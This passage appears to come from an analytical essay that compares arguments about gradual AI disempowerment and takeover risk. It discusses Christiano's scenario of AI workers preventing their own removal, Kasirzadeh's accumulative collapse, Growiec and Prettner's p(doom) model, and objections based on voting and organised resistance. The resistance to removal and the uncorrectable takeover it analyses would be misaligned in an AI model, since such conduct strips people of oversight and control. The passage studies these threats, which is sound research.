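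He thinks both problems are worse when progress is fast, so he partly agrees that a gradual transition is safer. But he gives a good reason to distrust a long quiet period. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do something expensive about the larger risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a related point about armed forces, where people might not notice a subtle loss of control until they have already given up their authority.

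Reversing the change could also become impractical. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to remove them.

Christiano's scenarios assume that researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want, so solving that technical problem would remove much of the danger he describes. Most of the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain, because their argument doesn't assume this failure.

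### Slow damage with a sudden end

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) questions the assumption that slow causes have slow effects by contrasting two kinds of catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligence reaches into every important system and causes a rapid collapse. In an accumulative one, many ordinary AI systems do local damage that gradually weakens society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it.

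Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that nobody can coordinate to stop.

This is a thought experiment and doesn't show how likely such a collapse is. Its last step is the weakest, because earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Still, her scenario doesn't require superintelligence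 or full automation, so it is the one most compatible with the weak claim.

### What Growiec and Prettner's results require

Growiec and Prettner study a much more complete change. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and calculate the probability of doom as

*p(doom)* = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ that it then takes over the main decisions, *p*₃ that its goals are bad for people from the start, and *p*₄ that its goals start out good but go wrong later and can't be corrected. If each is 50%, the result is about 19%. The result is zero if transformative AI never arrives or never takes over the main decisions.

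The formula gives zero because of what it counts. Growiec and Prettner say that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, and the formula would not count Kasirzadeh's cyberattack either. The zero therefore doesn't show that the weak claim implies safety.

They link growth to takeover through bottlenecks. As long as people do some of the essential thinking, the economy grows at about 1.75% a year. If machines do everything in either production or research, growth can rise to the rate at which computing power accumulates, perhaps 20% to 30% a year. Since management, politics and military command are among the essential tasks, explosive growth requires people to hand over those decisions too, which they might do willingly to keep up with competitors. Davidson and colleagues would reject this link because they find that partial automation can be enough for explosive growth.

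Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for growth of 30% a year. In their preferred case, the answer is a one-off extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. If the planner is less averse to risk, it is 45%. The gap is so wide because, in the preferred case, the benefit of consuming an amount *C* is

*u* = 2 − 2/√*C*

which can never exceed 2. Consumption of 1 is the subsistence level, at which the benefit is zero. Working backwards from the published results, consumption today must be about 47,000 times that level. People then already have 99.5% of the greatest possible benefit, so even enormous growth adds almost nothing worth risking lives for. If consumption started at 100 times subsistence, which seems more realistic, the same calculation would give a tolerable risk of about 6%. That would still justify great caution, but the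 0.28% figure is much less solid than it looks.

All of these limits apply to a world in which AI has already taken over, so they depend on far more than the weak claim. The competitive pressure to delegate decisions does not depend on AI having taken over, because firms and armies can face it long before machines can do everything.

### Voters, owners and organised resistance

The obvious objection to gradual disempowerment is that people will respond to it. The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* asks why we couldn't deal with such problems as they emerge. It says an AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, might become apparent too late. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI shares our goals, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, says people will still be able to vote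 and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue while mattering less and less. But pensioners are powerful in many democracies despite doing little paid work, so political influence doesn't depend only on labour. Pensioners are more secure than a whole population without work would be, however, because today's workers expect to retire and governments still need those workers.

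Owning shares may also protect people less than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting with most of the advantages. Many aristocrats remained rich, so the example is more a warning about losing influence than about becoming poor.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most detailed objection. He argues that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, protest movements and differences between countries. Textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the people AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters have already gone on strike, partly over AI.

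Jedlička is right that people are oddly passive in these scenarios. But Kulveit and colleagues would reply that strikes and revolts work because employers and rulers need people, and that AI reduces this need. Resistance can also fail, as it did for the machine-breakers. Nor would resistance necessarily make the transition safer, since Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

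In a gradual transition, people lose power to set limits as the problem becomes more obvious. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because firms and countries gain by evading them, but think people can still intervene. *Position* argues for passing AI taxes before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The institutional resilience that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge would also be easier to build while institutions still depend on people.

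### How complete automation has to be

The arguments differ greatly in how much work machines must take over.

| Argument | What it assumes about automation |
| --- | --- |
| Growiec and Prettner's extinction risk | Machines do every essential task in production or research, including the top decisions |
| Absolute disempowerment | Human work becomes nearly worthless, and nothing replaces the lost income |
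| Christiano's slow failure | AI runs important institutions, and people can no longer check it themselves |
| Kasirzadeh's collapse | Partial automation is enough if the damage accumulates and weakens society |
| Slow change is safe | People keep enough essential work to bargain with, or secure their power by other means before they lose it |

Partial automation can leave people with considerable bargaining power. In the simulation by Aghion, Jones and Jones, workers kept most of the income because their few remaining tasks were essential, so a strike would stop the economy. There may also be a long period in which AI works mainly alongside people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will face competition from teams of people and AI before they face it from AI alone. In that case some people would keep their influence, though influence might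 pass to those who control the best systems.

An average for the whole economy can barely change even when machines take over the tasks that matter most for power. Soldiers and police officers are a small fraction of the workforce, so replacing them with machines would have little effect on figures for jobs or growth. It would still remove one of the oldest limits on governments, the need for people willing to carry out their orders.
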